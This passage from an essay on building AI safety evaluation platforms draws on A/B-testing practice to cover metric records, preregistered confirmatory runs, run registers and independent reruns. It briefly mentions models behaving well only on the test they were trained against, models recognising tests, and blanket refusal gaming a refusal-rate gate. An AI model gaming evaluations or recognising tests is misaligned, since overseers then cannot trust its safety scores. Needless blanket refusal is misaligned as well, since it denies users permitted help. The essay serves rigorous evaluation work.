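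Other companies have had similar experiences. Diamantopoulos, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2019) report in *Engineering for a Science-Centric Experimentation Platform* that many teams at Netflix had their own software for calculating success metrics, which led to discrepancies. At the delivery company DoorDash, metrics had no clear owners, and anyone could adjust a metric's settings for a single analysis. Balasubramani (2023) explains in *Using Metrics Layer to Standardize and Scale Experimentation at DoorDash* that metrics are now defined in shared files with named owners. Changes must pass automated checks and a human review, and then take effect within minutes.

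Microsoft also keeps its definitions in one repository, and built a small language for writing them. Boucher, Knoblich and colleagues (2019), in *Automated metrics calculation in a dynamic heterogeneous environment*, give the example of average revenue per user, written as Avg(Sum<User>(Revenue)). The formula adds up each user's revenue, then averages across users. Because the definition names the unit, the software can choose the right variance formula, for instance when a metric counts pages and several pages come from the same user. A safety metric could likewise record that ten requests are rewordings of one scenario. The platform would then widen the confidence interval, so teams would not have to remember to.

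At Booking.com, two groups of engineers who don't review each other's code maintain separate systems that compute the same common metrics, and an alert goes out when the results differ. *Democratizing online controlled experiments at Booking.com* (Lopez Kaufman, Pitchforth and Vermeer, 2017) explains why this check is needed even for something as simple as cancellations. Customers, support staff and hotels can all cancel a booking, and if hotels get a new way to cancel, one system might include those cancellations while the other misses them. A safety platform could ask two engineers to calculate the refusal rate from the same stored replies, using only the written definition. If they get 80% and 91%, the definition needs more work.

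### Which metrics may decide a launch

*A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) reports that most Microsoft teams compute hundreds of metrics for an experiment but use only a handful to decide whether to launch. The paper sorts metrics by role. Data-quality metrics, such as the ratio of users in the two groups, show whether the experiment ran properly. Decision metrics, which Microsoft calls overall evaluation criteria, show whether the change succeeded. Guardrail metrics, such as a page's loading time, must not get much worse. Diagnostic metrics, such as clicks on one button, help explain why the other metrics changed.

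For the friendlier chatbot, the harm rates are guardrails. The number of missing replies is a data-quality metric, and the harm rate for phishing emails in Spanish is a diagnostic. If the team had instead retrained the model to stop helping with phishing, the phishing rate would be the decision metric.

Dmitriev and colleagues consider it ideal to have a single decision metric, which may combine several others. Schultzberg and colleagues reply that one number may not suit a large company with a diverse business. Safety adds a further problem, because nobody could tell from Gringras's data whether a combined score was reliable.

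Airbnb introduced its own hierarchy of metrics after some experiments had accumulated 100 or more and senior staff couldn't tell which ones mattered. Every experiment must now report the core metrics, a fixed list of critical business measures, even if the team expects no effect on them. Teams choose their own target metrics, which appear at the top of the page. Data engineers certify about half of all metrics, including every core metric, and closely audit changes to their definitions. Airbnb doesn't report whether any of this improved its decisions.

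Teams at Spotify used to make decisions in substantially different ways. The company's present rule combines success metrics, guardrails and quality checks with "deterioration metrics", which test every success and guardrail metric for a significant worsening. These tests catch cases in which a team has set too generous a margin. Suppose the chatbot's harm rate rises from 4% to 5%, with 10,000 requests per version. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 0.4 to 1.6 points, so the new version passes a non-inferiority test with a margin of 2 points. But it is also significantly worse, so it would not pass Spotify's rule.

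Deterioration metrics are easy to add because nobody has to choose a margin. They only test whether a measure got significantly worse, so a harmful change can pass when there is too little data to detect the harm. Schultzberg and colleagues accept this weakness to keep the system simple. A safety platform can use such tests as a backup check on measures that nobody expected to change, but harms the company already worries about need a guardrail metric with a chosen margin.

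The rule also has to account for the number of tests. Schultzberg and colleagues simulated a version with five success metrics, five guardrails and four other checks, all independent. A truly good change passed 26% of the time without correction and 86% of the time with the corrections they recommend. They add that experimenters hesitate to include guardrails that need a large sample. If a team leaves out such a metric but still consults it when deciding, the company no longer knows what risk it is taking.

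Spotify has published more figures than the others. Its *Beyond Winning* reports that about 12% of experiments in the company's two busiest divisions find an improvement, while about 64% give a result clear enough to act on, such as a detected regression. The 64% figure ranges from 16% to 76% between teams. Spotify says that adding reviewers can change it drastically, but gives no numbers.

The most striking figure is hard to interpret. Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, writes that Spotify rolls back 42% of its experiments after guardrail metrics detect regressions. Further down, he includes changes that merely failed to improve their target metric. Guardrails presumably stop a good many bad changes at Spotify, but an outsider can't tell how many, because the company has published this figure without a consistent definition. (The article is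 also on a site that sells Spotify's platform.)

### Metrics that move for the wrong reason

People can misread a metric even when it is clearly defined. Dmitriev and colleagues describe twelve ways this happened at Microsoft, several of which could easily happen in a safety evaluation.

MSN once changed the links on its home page to open in a new tab. The change was one line of code, but the page's average loading time rose by 8.3%. Readers had previously returned to the home page with the back button, which reloads it quickly from the browser's memory. After the change, the page stayed open in its old tab, so they didn't need to reload it. Page loads fell by 7.8%, and the average rose because the missing loads were mostly fast.

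A harm rate per reply can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the old chatbot gives 1,000 replies across 500 test conversations, and 40 conversations include one harmful reply each. The new version asks more clarifying questions, so it gives 2,000 replies across 500 conversations, and 60 conversations include one harmful reply each. The rate per reply falls from 4% to 3%, but the share of conversations with a harmful reply rises from 8% to 12%.

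In another MSN experiment, the team moved a section higher up the page from near the bottom. Its click-through rate fell by 40% because views tripled while clicks rose by only 74%. Revenue went up, and the experiment was a success. Dmitriev and colleagues recommend always showing the numerator and denominator beside a ratio, which would also have revealed the chatbot's extra 1,000 replies.

A third case involved a new ranking algorithm for the search engine Bing. Some users saw extra links under a search result and some didn't. Visits per user rose significantly in both groups, but not across all users combined. The new algorithm showed the links to fewer people. Those who changed groups were less active than the average for the group they left and more active than the average for the group they joined, so their move raised both averages.

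This effect, known as Simpson's paradox, could make a chatbot look safer when it isn't. Suppose the old version searches the web for 100 of 500 harmful requests and answers 20 of those harmfully (20%), and 15 of the other 400 (3.8%). The new version searches for 200 of the same requests and answers 30 of those harmfully (15%), and 5 of the other 300 (1.7%). Both rates have fallen, yet each version gave 35 harmful answers in total. The platform should check whether the group sizes changed and preferably group requests by something the model can't influence, such as topic.

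### What a platform hides from its users

A self-serve platform is popular largely because it spares people these details. Kluck and Vermeer (2017), in *Leaky Abstraction In Online Experimentation Platforms*, argue from their experience at Booking.com that no platform can hide them completely. They list four things that platforms usually decide for the user:

- what the experiment counts as one unit, for instance a person or a visit
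- how it selects a sample to represent future users
- how it defines and calculates each metric
- whether a change in a metric is good or bad

In one example, a feature seemed to increase clicks. The platform counted a click when a message from the browser reached its server, and some browsers drop that message if the user leaves the page quickly. The feature added a short delay, so more of the messages arrived, and the count could rise even if users clicked no more than before.

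Changes in a new model can distort a safety evaluation in the same way. If the judge reads only the first 500 words of a reply, a version that starts with a long introduction may get a lower harm rate because the harmful part comes after the cutoff. A dashboard may also show a higher refusal rate in green, as an improvement, when the model is only refusing more harmless requests.

Kluck and Vermeer recommend telling users about the platform's choices, offering expert reviews, and adding automatic warnings for known problems. They offer a way of thinking about mistakes but didn't measure how common the mistakes are or how well the remedies work.

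### The record behind a safety metric

A safety platform can attach a record of these choices to each metric for its users to see. The record below is an invented example for one of the chatbot's guardrails.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Phishing help rate, version 3 |
| Behaviour claimed | The chatbot gives text or advice that makes a phishing attempt easier |
| Items | 600 requests from 150 scenarios, in English, hidden from the teams that train the model |
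| Judge and rubric | Judge model and its exact version; grading instructions, version 7; date and result of the last anchor-set check |
| Numerator | Replies that give at least partial help |
| Denominator | All 600 scheduled requests |
| Refusals and errors | A refusal followed by useful help counts as help. A filter's block counts as a refusal if customers have the same filter. Missing replies count as help until the team recovers them. |
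| Known blind spots | Other languages, long conversations, models that recognise the test |
| Permitted uses | Release gate for chat products; not for agents or comparisons with other companies |
| Owner | A named person outside the teams that train the model |
| Retirement rule | Review every six months; retire if the judge fails its anchor check or the requests no longer resemble current abuse |

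The numerator counts replies with "at least partial help" because a fall in partial help alone could mean either that the model now refuses those requests or that it now answers them fully. Microsoft's *STEDII Properties of a Good Metric* advises designing metrics so that everyone can tell whether a movement is good or bad, and gives a similar example with page views. The platform could add a second metric for full help, since a shift from partial to full help wouldn't change the first.

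Microsoft also says that almost every metric has a blind spot, and that each metric's description should state when not to use it. For example, page-loading time is no longer a valid metric if the new version starts loading the page before the user asks for it. Microsoft recommends that at least one person who didn't help create a metric be able to understand its goal and importance.

The record would be more useful if it included the smallest change the metric can reliably detect. In one MSN experiment, page views per user rose by 0.5%, which would matter to a business of that size, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. A change had to be at least 7.8% for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A team that knows this limit beforehand is less likely to report that nothing changed.

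Any change that affects the score should create a new version of the metric, so that the platform can detect that the stored baseline has expired. AI agents should take definitions from the same records, similar to how Meta's agent works from written instructions.

Someone other than a metric's author should certify it before it is used to decide whether a model launches. The reviewer could check that a known-unsafe model fails, that the judge passes its anchor check, and that an outsider can reproduce the rate from stored replies. The team whose model is being evaluated shouldn't have a vote.

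### Slow reviews and frozen mistakes

Central control has drawbacks. In the first version of Minerva, someone who needed a new metric had to add it and wait for the system to calculate its past values, or write a separate query and bypass the official definition. Xie and Mao also describe a "metric swamp" of temporary metrics that people added and never removed. The second version lets people define a metric in their own working files and calculate it on demand.

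Much of that delay came from computation rather than reviews. Data scientists at Netflix can test a metric by running the platform's code on their own computers, then contribute it to the shared collection. DoorDash reports that its average analysis became ten times faster after it standardised its metrics, though it credits a new calculation system for the speedup. These cases suggest that shared definitions needn't slow everyday work. A safety platform can keep the delay small by requiring a full review only for the few metrics used to open a gate.

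A company may also keep a poor metric for years because replacing it would break comparisons with the past. Bing dealt with this by testing proposed metrics on a collection of past experiments. *Measuring Metrics* (2016) reports that this substantially improved Bing's metrics. According to Microsoft, such a collection should consist of experiments whose true effect people are confident about.

A safety platform could store replies from pairs of models where people have established which model is more harmful. A proposed metric should rank the models in each pair correctly, ideally with fewer requests than the old metric. Bing had years of experiments to draw on, but a safety team may have only a handful of pairs with a known answer. The team should therefore report the old and new metrics side by side for several releases before retiring the old one.

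### When a mandatory metric becomes a target

If every team has to pass the same metric, some will train their models to do well on it, and the result can then be misleading. In Anthropic's experiment with blackmail scenarios, for example, training nearly eliminated misbehaviour on one test but not on separate audits. A model that refuses everything would pass a gate based only on the refusal rate.

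Spotify considered this problem for its own measure of useful experiments. A team could raise its share of useful experiments by declaring that only large effects matter, because more of its experiments would then count as precise enough. Spotify therefore recommends also tracking the precision, number and success rate of experiments. Similarly, a safety platform can pair the refusal rate with a limit on how often the model refuses harmless requests.

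A sudden improvement also deserves suspicion. When MSN replaced a button for web email with one that opened a desktop program, clicks on the button rose by 28%. Dmitriev and colleagues believe that confused users kept clicking because they expected it to open web email. Microsoft now has automatic alerts for unexpectedly large changes in a metric, in either direction. If a chatbot's harm rate falls from 4% to 0.2% overnight, someone should read the replies before accepting the result.

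The platform can also compare its metrics with what happens in real use. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* advises checking whether the version an AI judge prefers does better with users, since the judge may be rewarding superficial features. For a chatbot, the platform could compare the harm rate in its evaluations with confirmed abuse reports per million conversations. If the harm rate falls over several releases while confirmed abuse stays the same, the metric may have stopped measuring the harm. But abuse reports are incomplete, and some serious harms are too rare to compare this way.

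None of this fully prevents teams from training to the metric. But without a mandatory metric, each team could choose the definition that suits it best, as the product team did with its 91% figure.

### Safety scores that track capability

A safety score can also improve because the model has become generally more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined models' results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then measured how closely various safety tests correlated with it. Some, including TruthfulQA, correlated closely, while resistance to jailbreaks did so much less. On a test of hazardous knowledge, more capable models looked more dangerous. The title refers to the risk that a company will present ordinary capability gains as progress in safety.

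Those models are now old, and later evidence is mixed. Newer generations of small models often did worse on Fan and colleagues' safety tests, and the UK AI Security Institute found no consistent link between capability and cheating. But in *EvalDetectBench*, the newest model in each commercial family was the best at recognising tests, so greater capability might improve a safety score without improving behaviour in real use. None of these studies repeats the 2024 calculation.

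A metric that tracks capability can still be useful, because users benefit when a more capable model tells them fewer falsehoods, whatever the cause. But the company can't credit its safety training for the improvement. To measure that training's effect, it should compare the same model before and after the training and check that general capability has barely changed. The metric's record should list any strong correlation with capability among the metric's blind spots.

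### Metrics that cannot open a gate

Certified metrics cover only harms that someone has already thought of, so teams also need to be able to create their own. At Booking.com, anyone can create a metric, but an experiment's owner must name in advance the ones that will support its hypothesis. Lopez Kaufman and colleagues say that this rule, together with a culture of peer review, considerably reduces p-hacking, though they give no figures.

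A safety platform could let anyone create exploratory metrics and share the results, but use only certified metrics to decide whether a model passes a release gate. A team whose model fails the certified phishing test then can't get it through the gate by searching 20 other metrics for one that makes it look safe. A bad result on an exploratory metric should still be grounds for an investigation, and for delaying the release if people confirm the harm.

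If the harm is real, the metric is a good candidate for certification. It will need new requests first, because the team has already seen how its model handles the old ones.

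## Fixing the decision rule in advance and recording every run

Even with a certified metric, a team can skew the result by picking a favourable scaffold, stopping early, or repeating the test until the model passes. A platform can limit this by separating confirmatory runs from exploratory ones. In a confirmatory run, the team fixes the configuration and the decision rule before anyone sees a result. All other runs are exploratory. Teams can do as many of these as they like and change anything along the way, but only a confirmatory run can satisfy a release gate.

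An engineer can reasonably try 40 prompts in an afternoon to find out why a chatbot gives in to flattery, but reporting the best of the 40 results as the chatbot's safety score would be misleading.

A preregistration is a plan that researchers file before collecting data. Gringras considers it the most important protection against explaining results away afterwards, but describes it as "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation.

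### Why a shop can afford more mistakes

Product teams often do without such plans. In a blog post, *In defense of false positives (why you can't fail with A/B tests)*, Bernhardsson (2014) argues that companies probably benefit from A/B tests even if they run them badly, because a false positive might leave a website with the wrong button colour or some unnecessary code, while a real improvement can be worth a lot.

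Suppose, with invented values, that a real improvement earns a shop $10,000 and a useless change costs it $1,000. If 22% of the apparent winners are false, the average gain from launching one is

0.78 × 10,000 − 0.22 × 1,000 = $7,580.

If a false winner costs $100,000 instead, the average launch loses $14,200. Bernhardsson draws the same contrast between website tests and drug trials, where a false positive can mean selling a useless drug with serious side effects. A test of whether a chatbot has become safer is more like a drug trial.

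He also reassures product teams that a feature can't be horrible if the metrics aren't falling sharply, but that doesn't hold for safety. A user who gets a chatbot to write a convincing phishing email is satisfied, and the victim never appears in the company's metrics. His argument also concerns only false positives, whereas a release gate mainly has to guard against missed harm.

Still, the argument suits exploratory runs, where a false lead wastes a few hours of an engineer's time. Even Bernhardsson tells his readers not to pick the metric after the test.

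### A confirmatory run, step by step

Suppose the chatbot team wants to release its friendlier version (all numbers here are invented). The team starts with a question it can answer with data: is the new version's rate of help with phishing less than 2 percentage points above the old version's? The company set that margin, so the team can't choose a more generous one. The team then fixes the configuration for both versions, including the judge.

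The team then chooses the sample size. If both versions have a true rate of 4%, it needs about 1,200 requests per version for an 80% chance of passing. The team also decides to count a missing reply as harmful until the platform recovers it, and to let the platform resend a request only after a fault on the operators' list, such as a lost connection.

The decision rule covers every outcome. The new version passes if the 90% confidence interval for the increase lies entirely below 2 points and fails if it lies entirely above. Any other result is inconclusive, and the version does not pass. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026), which follows a strict protocol of this kind, also fixes the wording of each possible conclusion in advance. Its first three gates all failed, and each failure determined the design of the next stage.

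The team submits the plan, and the platform stores it with the time and a checksum that would reveal any later edit. The platform releases the test requests and starts the run only after the plan is stored. The old version gives 48 harmful answers (4.0%) and the new one gives 54 (4.5%). The interval for the increase runs from about −0.9 to +1.9 points, so the new version passes.

Finally, the platform compares the plan with what the software did and reports every difference. For instance, if the provider served a newer judge than the one named in the plan, the run becomes exploratory unless the plan allowed for the change.

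Some researchers already work this way. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (Bronder, 2026), an unlogged departure from the plan voids the planned decision. The logs record which version of the code each run used and whether it included unsaved changes. For one series of tests, Bronder filed the rules 18 seconds before the run began. He discloses that he drafted another plan while the run was under way, but before he read any results.

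*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) includes a table of every plan, amendment and result in order, with a column showing which runs each plan or amendment preceded. One amendment was necessary because a provider rejected the temperature setting. A platform could produce such a table automatically.

The record of each run should show separately whether the run followed its plan and whether the model passed. Zhu and Chang (2026) do this for a simulated system in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*. Of their 72 planned comparisons, 18 had too little data for a verdict, and they report that outcome instead of dropping those comparisons.

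### What belongs in the plan

Vaccaro designed a registration template for behavioural experiments with AI agents, and most of it would suit a safety evaluation.

| Field | What the researcher states |
|---|---|
| Models | Exact versions and access dates; for open-weight models, the exact weights and any compression |
| Settings | Sampling settings, random seeds, limits on length and time, number of retries |
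| Prompts | The full wording of all instructions and examples, and how the system retrieves any documents |
| Pilot history | How many prompts and which models the researcher tried, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis |
| Type of analysis | Confirmatory or exploratory, for each analysis |
| Decision | Main outcome, statistical test and threshold |
| AI judge | Version, grading prompt, and what happens if judges disagree or refuse |
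| Exclusions | Treatment of malformed, refused and filtered replies |
| Robustness checks | Every planned variation, with a commitment to report them all |
| Stages | Rules for changing the design after a pilot |
| Sharing | Whether and where others can get the replies and code |
| Attestation | A statement that data collection hasn't begun |

The pilot history matters because a team can register a strict plan after it has already picked the most favorable setup. Suppose the chatbot team tries 15 versions of the standing instructions and registers the one with the lowest harm rate. A confirmatory run on new requests will measure that version accurately but won't show that the other 14 looked worse. Vaccaro doesn't regard such piloting as misconduct, since prompts need development, but readers should know about it. Her template relies on researchers to disclose it, whereas a platform can fill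 in the pilot history from its own records.

The field for stages keeps the plan from being too rigid. In Vaccaro's example, the researcher will use harder questions if accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90%. A safety team could commit to using harder requests if the old chatbot gives no harmful answers to the first 200.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, also asks evaluators to record how they expect the result to compare with the baseline. On a safety platform, this would make suspiciously good results easier to spot.

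Microsoft's *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation* describes similar preparation for A/B tests. Teams state a hypothesis that their metrics could disprove, split a complex change into simple ones, and check that enough users will encounter the change. They also report a fixed set of core metrics for every experiment, as at Airbnb.

A configuration error at Microsoft News removed the search box from both versions of a page being tested. User satisfaction fell sharply, but comparing the two versions revealed nothing because both had the same fault. Microsoft found the problem by comparing them with the ordinary page. A safety team can take the same precaution by also testing the chatbot as customers use it, in case the test set-up has accidentally left an extra filter on for both versions.

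Before an experiment, Microsoft's Seedfinder tool tries a few hundred random ways of dividing users into groups and picks one in which the groups behaved alike in the past. This is legitimate because the new feature hasn't affected anyone yet. Copying the technique carelessly would be dangerous, because a safety team that tried hundreds of random seeds for its model and kept the best result would be cherry-picking.

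Microsoft also releases changes gradually, for example to 1% of users, then 5%, then 10%. This limits the damage if a test has missed something. It can't replace the gate, because at the 100,000 harmful requests a month assumed earlier, 1% of users would still send about 1,000.

### What registration changed in other sciences

One example from medicine is *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), which examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. By the time the other 25 were published, researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, and only two of them (8%) found a benefit on it. But 12 of those 25 trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their main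 outcome after seeing the results, the success rate might have barely fallen.

Registration may not explain the whole drop. All the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so any other change around 2000 could have contributed.

Evidence from economics suggests that the detail of the plan matters. In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) analysed 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials and found no sign that registration alone reduced p-hacking. Registered studies with a detailed analysis plan showed less p-hacking, at least around the 5% threshold, but only 44 of the 83 registered articles had such a plan. Brodeur and colleagues caution that the benefit might not last if journals made plans compulsory, as a release gate would.

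*Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The average share of positive results was almost the same, at 69% and 68%. Neither this share nor the effect sizes differed significantly, although Vaccaro cites the paper as evidence that preregistration leads to smaller effects and more null results. Preregistered studies had larger samples (a median of 216 against 116) and more often included a calculation of the sample size needed.

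Registered reports, a stricter format, seem to work better. Reviewers assess the plan and the journal decides whether to publish before the researchers collect data. An earlier study that van den Akker and colleagues describe found positive results in 44% of registered reports and 96% of ordinary articles. A safety platform could similarly have someone outside the team approve each confirmatory plan in advance.

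Plans also fail when nobody checks them. Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026), in *The Uptake of Preregistration*, looked at 134 preregistered sports-science papers that stated a hypothesis. In 93 of them (69%), the original registration had a different hypothesis or none. On a platform, software can compare every run with its plan.

Following a registered plan isn't enough if the gate requires only "no significant worsening", because a team could register a test with just 50 requests, which could miss a real worsening. The plan also needs a margin for acceptable worsening and enough requests to test against it.

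### The run register

The platform needs a run register, a complete record of every run, including failed and abandoned ones, because a plan can't show how many other plans came before it. Each entry should contain the plan or the label "exploratory", the full configuration, who started the run and when, the outcome, and a link to the replies. The software has to create the entry before it sends the first request, so that a run someone cancels halfway is still recorded. Nobody should be able to delete an entry, only add a correction.

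Suppose a team's release report says that its chatbot passed the phishing gate. The register might show this invented history:

| Attempt | Change since the last attempt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First attempt | Fail |
| 2 | None | Fail |
| 3 | More cautious standing instructions | Inconclusive |
| 4 | None | Cancelled after 700 requests |
| 5 | Model retrained | Fail |
| 6 | None | Inconclusive |
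| 7 | None | Server fault, no score shown |
| 8 | New exclusion rule | Inconclusive |
| 9 | None | Pass |

If an unacceptable model has a 5% chance of passing each time, it has a 37% chance of passing at least once in nine attempts on fresh requests. In the last two rows, the same model under the same configuration got an inconclusive result and then passed. A reviewer should pool those two runs instead of accepting the second.

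It is harder to say whether retraining should restart the count. The model retrained after attempt 5 may really be safer, but if any retraining restarted the count, a team could restart it with a trivial change. It is simpler to count all attempts to get one product through one gate.

The number of recorded runs can also affect the decision automatically. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit protocol in which every confirmatory audit that starts uses up part of a fixed error allowance, even if nobody finishes it. If a 5% allowance were spread evenly over ten attempts, each would have to pass at the 0.5% level, which takes about 1.9 times as many requests as a single attempt at the 5% level. A company could instead put most of the allowance on the first attempt, which would reward teams for getting it right the first time.

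Ning and colleagues designed their protocol to test whether AI research agents have made real discoveries. They assume that people claiming a discovery may act strategically, so the protocol has an independent authority hold the test and the records. They ran their own demonstrations without such an authority, so they call the results local decisions and issued no formal certificates.

Everyone in the company should be able to see that a run happened, what it tested and how it ended. Far fewer people should have access to the hidden requests and dangerous replies. Outside auditors need the whole register, and the public should at least learn how many attempts a published pass took.

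Managers also shouldn't judge teams by their failed exploratory runs. If they do, engineers will test models on their own computers, where the register can't record the runs. Any register has this weakness, but the company can reduce it by accepting only results from the platform and comparing the register with its bills from model providers.

### Hidden requests and a second team

Confirmatory runs should use test requests from a pool the team has never seen. To help the team understand a failure, the platform can reveal some of the requests and move them permanently to the exploratory set. Even a hidden pool becomes less useful with reuse, so people have to keep adding new requests.

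For important decisions, a second team can repeat the run from the written plan, using its own code and fresh requests. If an unacceptable model has a 5% chance of passing each run by luck, it has a 0.25% chance of passing both. But a good model with an 80% chance of passing each run would pass both only 64% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 1,600 requests per run instead of 1,200.

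The 0.25% accounts only for chance errors, not for mistakes that the same judge repeats in both runs. The second team should therefore use a different judge, after testing it on the anchor set. The company also has to decide beforehand what happens if the two runs disagree. The safest rule is to keep the gate closed until someone finds out why they disagree.

### The rounded corners that didn't work

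A well-documented case from A/B testing shows what independent reruns can achieve. In 2023, Biswas, Abell and Chacko reported in the *Journal of Consumer Research* that rounding the corners of web elements raised the click-through rate by 55%. In their A/B test, 53 of 474 visits to the rounded version led to a click, compared with 32 of 445 visits to the square one (p = 0.037).

In *Power Analysis is Essential*, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) doubted this because website changes rarely improve a metric by more than 2% or 3%. While their first two tests were running, they asked 87 experienced testers to predict the effect. The median prediction was 0.1%, and the highest was 8.2%.

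The researchers ran three experiments, one at the theme park SeaWorld Orlando and two at Norwegian shops, and fixed the metric and duration of each in advance. They also announced the smallest effect they wanted to be able to detect, which was a relative change of 2% for the Norwegian tests and 0.5% for SeaWorld.

| Test | Users or visits | Square | Rounded | Relative change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
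| Original | 919 visits | 7.19% | 11.18% | +55% | 0.037 |
| SeaWorld Orlando | 2.9 million users | 47.13% | 47.21% | +0.16% | 0.20 |
| Obs-BYGG | 2.3 million users | 5.43% | 5.45% | +0.29% | 0.60 |
| Obs | 2.0 million users | 10.07% | 10.14% | +0.73% | 0.09 |

None of the reruns found a significant effect, and the combined estimate was 0.21%. Rounded corners may still help a little, but the effect is probably hundreds of times smaller than originally claimed. The original test had only a 3% chance of detecting a 2% improvement, so any significant result was likely to be a large overestimate.

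The reruns weren't exact copies. The original website no longer exists, and the Norwegian shops changed only one button. Kohavi and colleagues don't think these differences could explain such a large gap.

The advance plan also settled a possible dispute over which p-value to use. SeaWorld's testing software, which uses a sequential method, gave 0.08, while the ordinary method gave 0.20. Kohavi and colleagues had already said they would use the ordinary method.

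A safety team can easily end up in the same position as the original researchers. Suppose the old chatbot gives 20 harmful answers to 500 requests and the retrained one gives 9. The p-value is about 0.04, and the team announces that it has cut harm by more than half. A rerun with another 500 requests wouldn't settle much, because the team would need about 5,300 requests per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a smaller but still useful fall from 4% to 3%.

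The case also suggests how a company can register a plan without giving away secrets. Kohavi and colleagues couldn't publicly register theirs beforehand because a confidentiality agreement covered the sites' traffic figures. A registry for economics trials later approved the experiments after reviewing time-stamped versions of their public documents. An AI company could publish only the checksum of its plan and reveal the plan after the run. But it could publish ten checksums and reveal only the plan that worked, so someone outside the company has to hold the full list of checksums.

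### Plans that are vague, pointless or wrong

Some researchers doubt that registration makes sense when a new experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that this makes it more necessary, because nothing else discourages people from searching for the result they want. She is probably right about claims and gates, but the sceptics have a point about everyday debugging, so exploratory runs need no plan.

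Vague plans are a more serious problem, because a promise to "evaluate safety with appropriate metrics" rules out nothing. The platform can block a confirmatory run until every field in the plan has a value that software can check.

A precise plan for a bad test is harder to guard against, as when Gringras registered factual questions as a test of sycophancy. In another example, *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, Otterson (2026) fixed his hypotheses and success criteria before comparing how well two AI models write tests that catch software bugs. An early analysis showed a very large difference between the models, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁵, but almost all of it came from a limit on output length that had silently cut off the wordier model's replies.

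A review of the finished analysis caught this, and the difference was no longer significant after Otterson fixed it. In a further review, another AI model found that the methods he was comparing hadn't started from the same initial tests. He then registered a second experiment without that flaw. Replies were cut off three more times, but his software now detected the cutoffs.

A team that discovers such a mistake should publish the planned analysis, explain why it is wrong, and then register a corrected test on new requests. If the team instead repairs the analysis and reports the new number as confirmatory, readers cannot tell whether it was correcting a mistake or searching for a better result.

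### Harm found in an exploratory run

Suppose the engineer investigating flattery notices that the chatbot has explained how to track an ex-partner's phone. Her run had no plan, and she found the reply after trying many prompts. She should still report it the same day, with the full configuration and the reply. The label "exploratory" limits what a team may claim about safety, but the team must never use it as an excuse to ignore bad results.

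Somebody else then repeats the request, perhaps 20 times. If the chatbot gives the harmful answer again, the company knows that it can happen and doesn't need a registered plan before fixing it or delaying the release. An exploratory run isn't enough to approve a release, however.

The engineer's own runs can't show how often the harm happens, because she was changing her prompts in response to what she saw. To estimate the rate, the safety team should write new requests about tracking people, register a plan and then do a confirmatory run. If that run produces no harmful answers, the harm is probably uncommon, but the original reply still needs a fix.

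Sometimes the fix is urgent, for instance when criminals are already using the chatbot. A named person should then be able to release a new filter without waiting for a confirmatory run. The exception would go in the register, and the approval would expire after, say, two weeks unless the filter had passed a confirmatory run.
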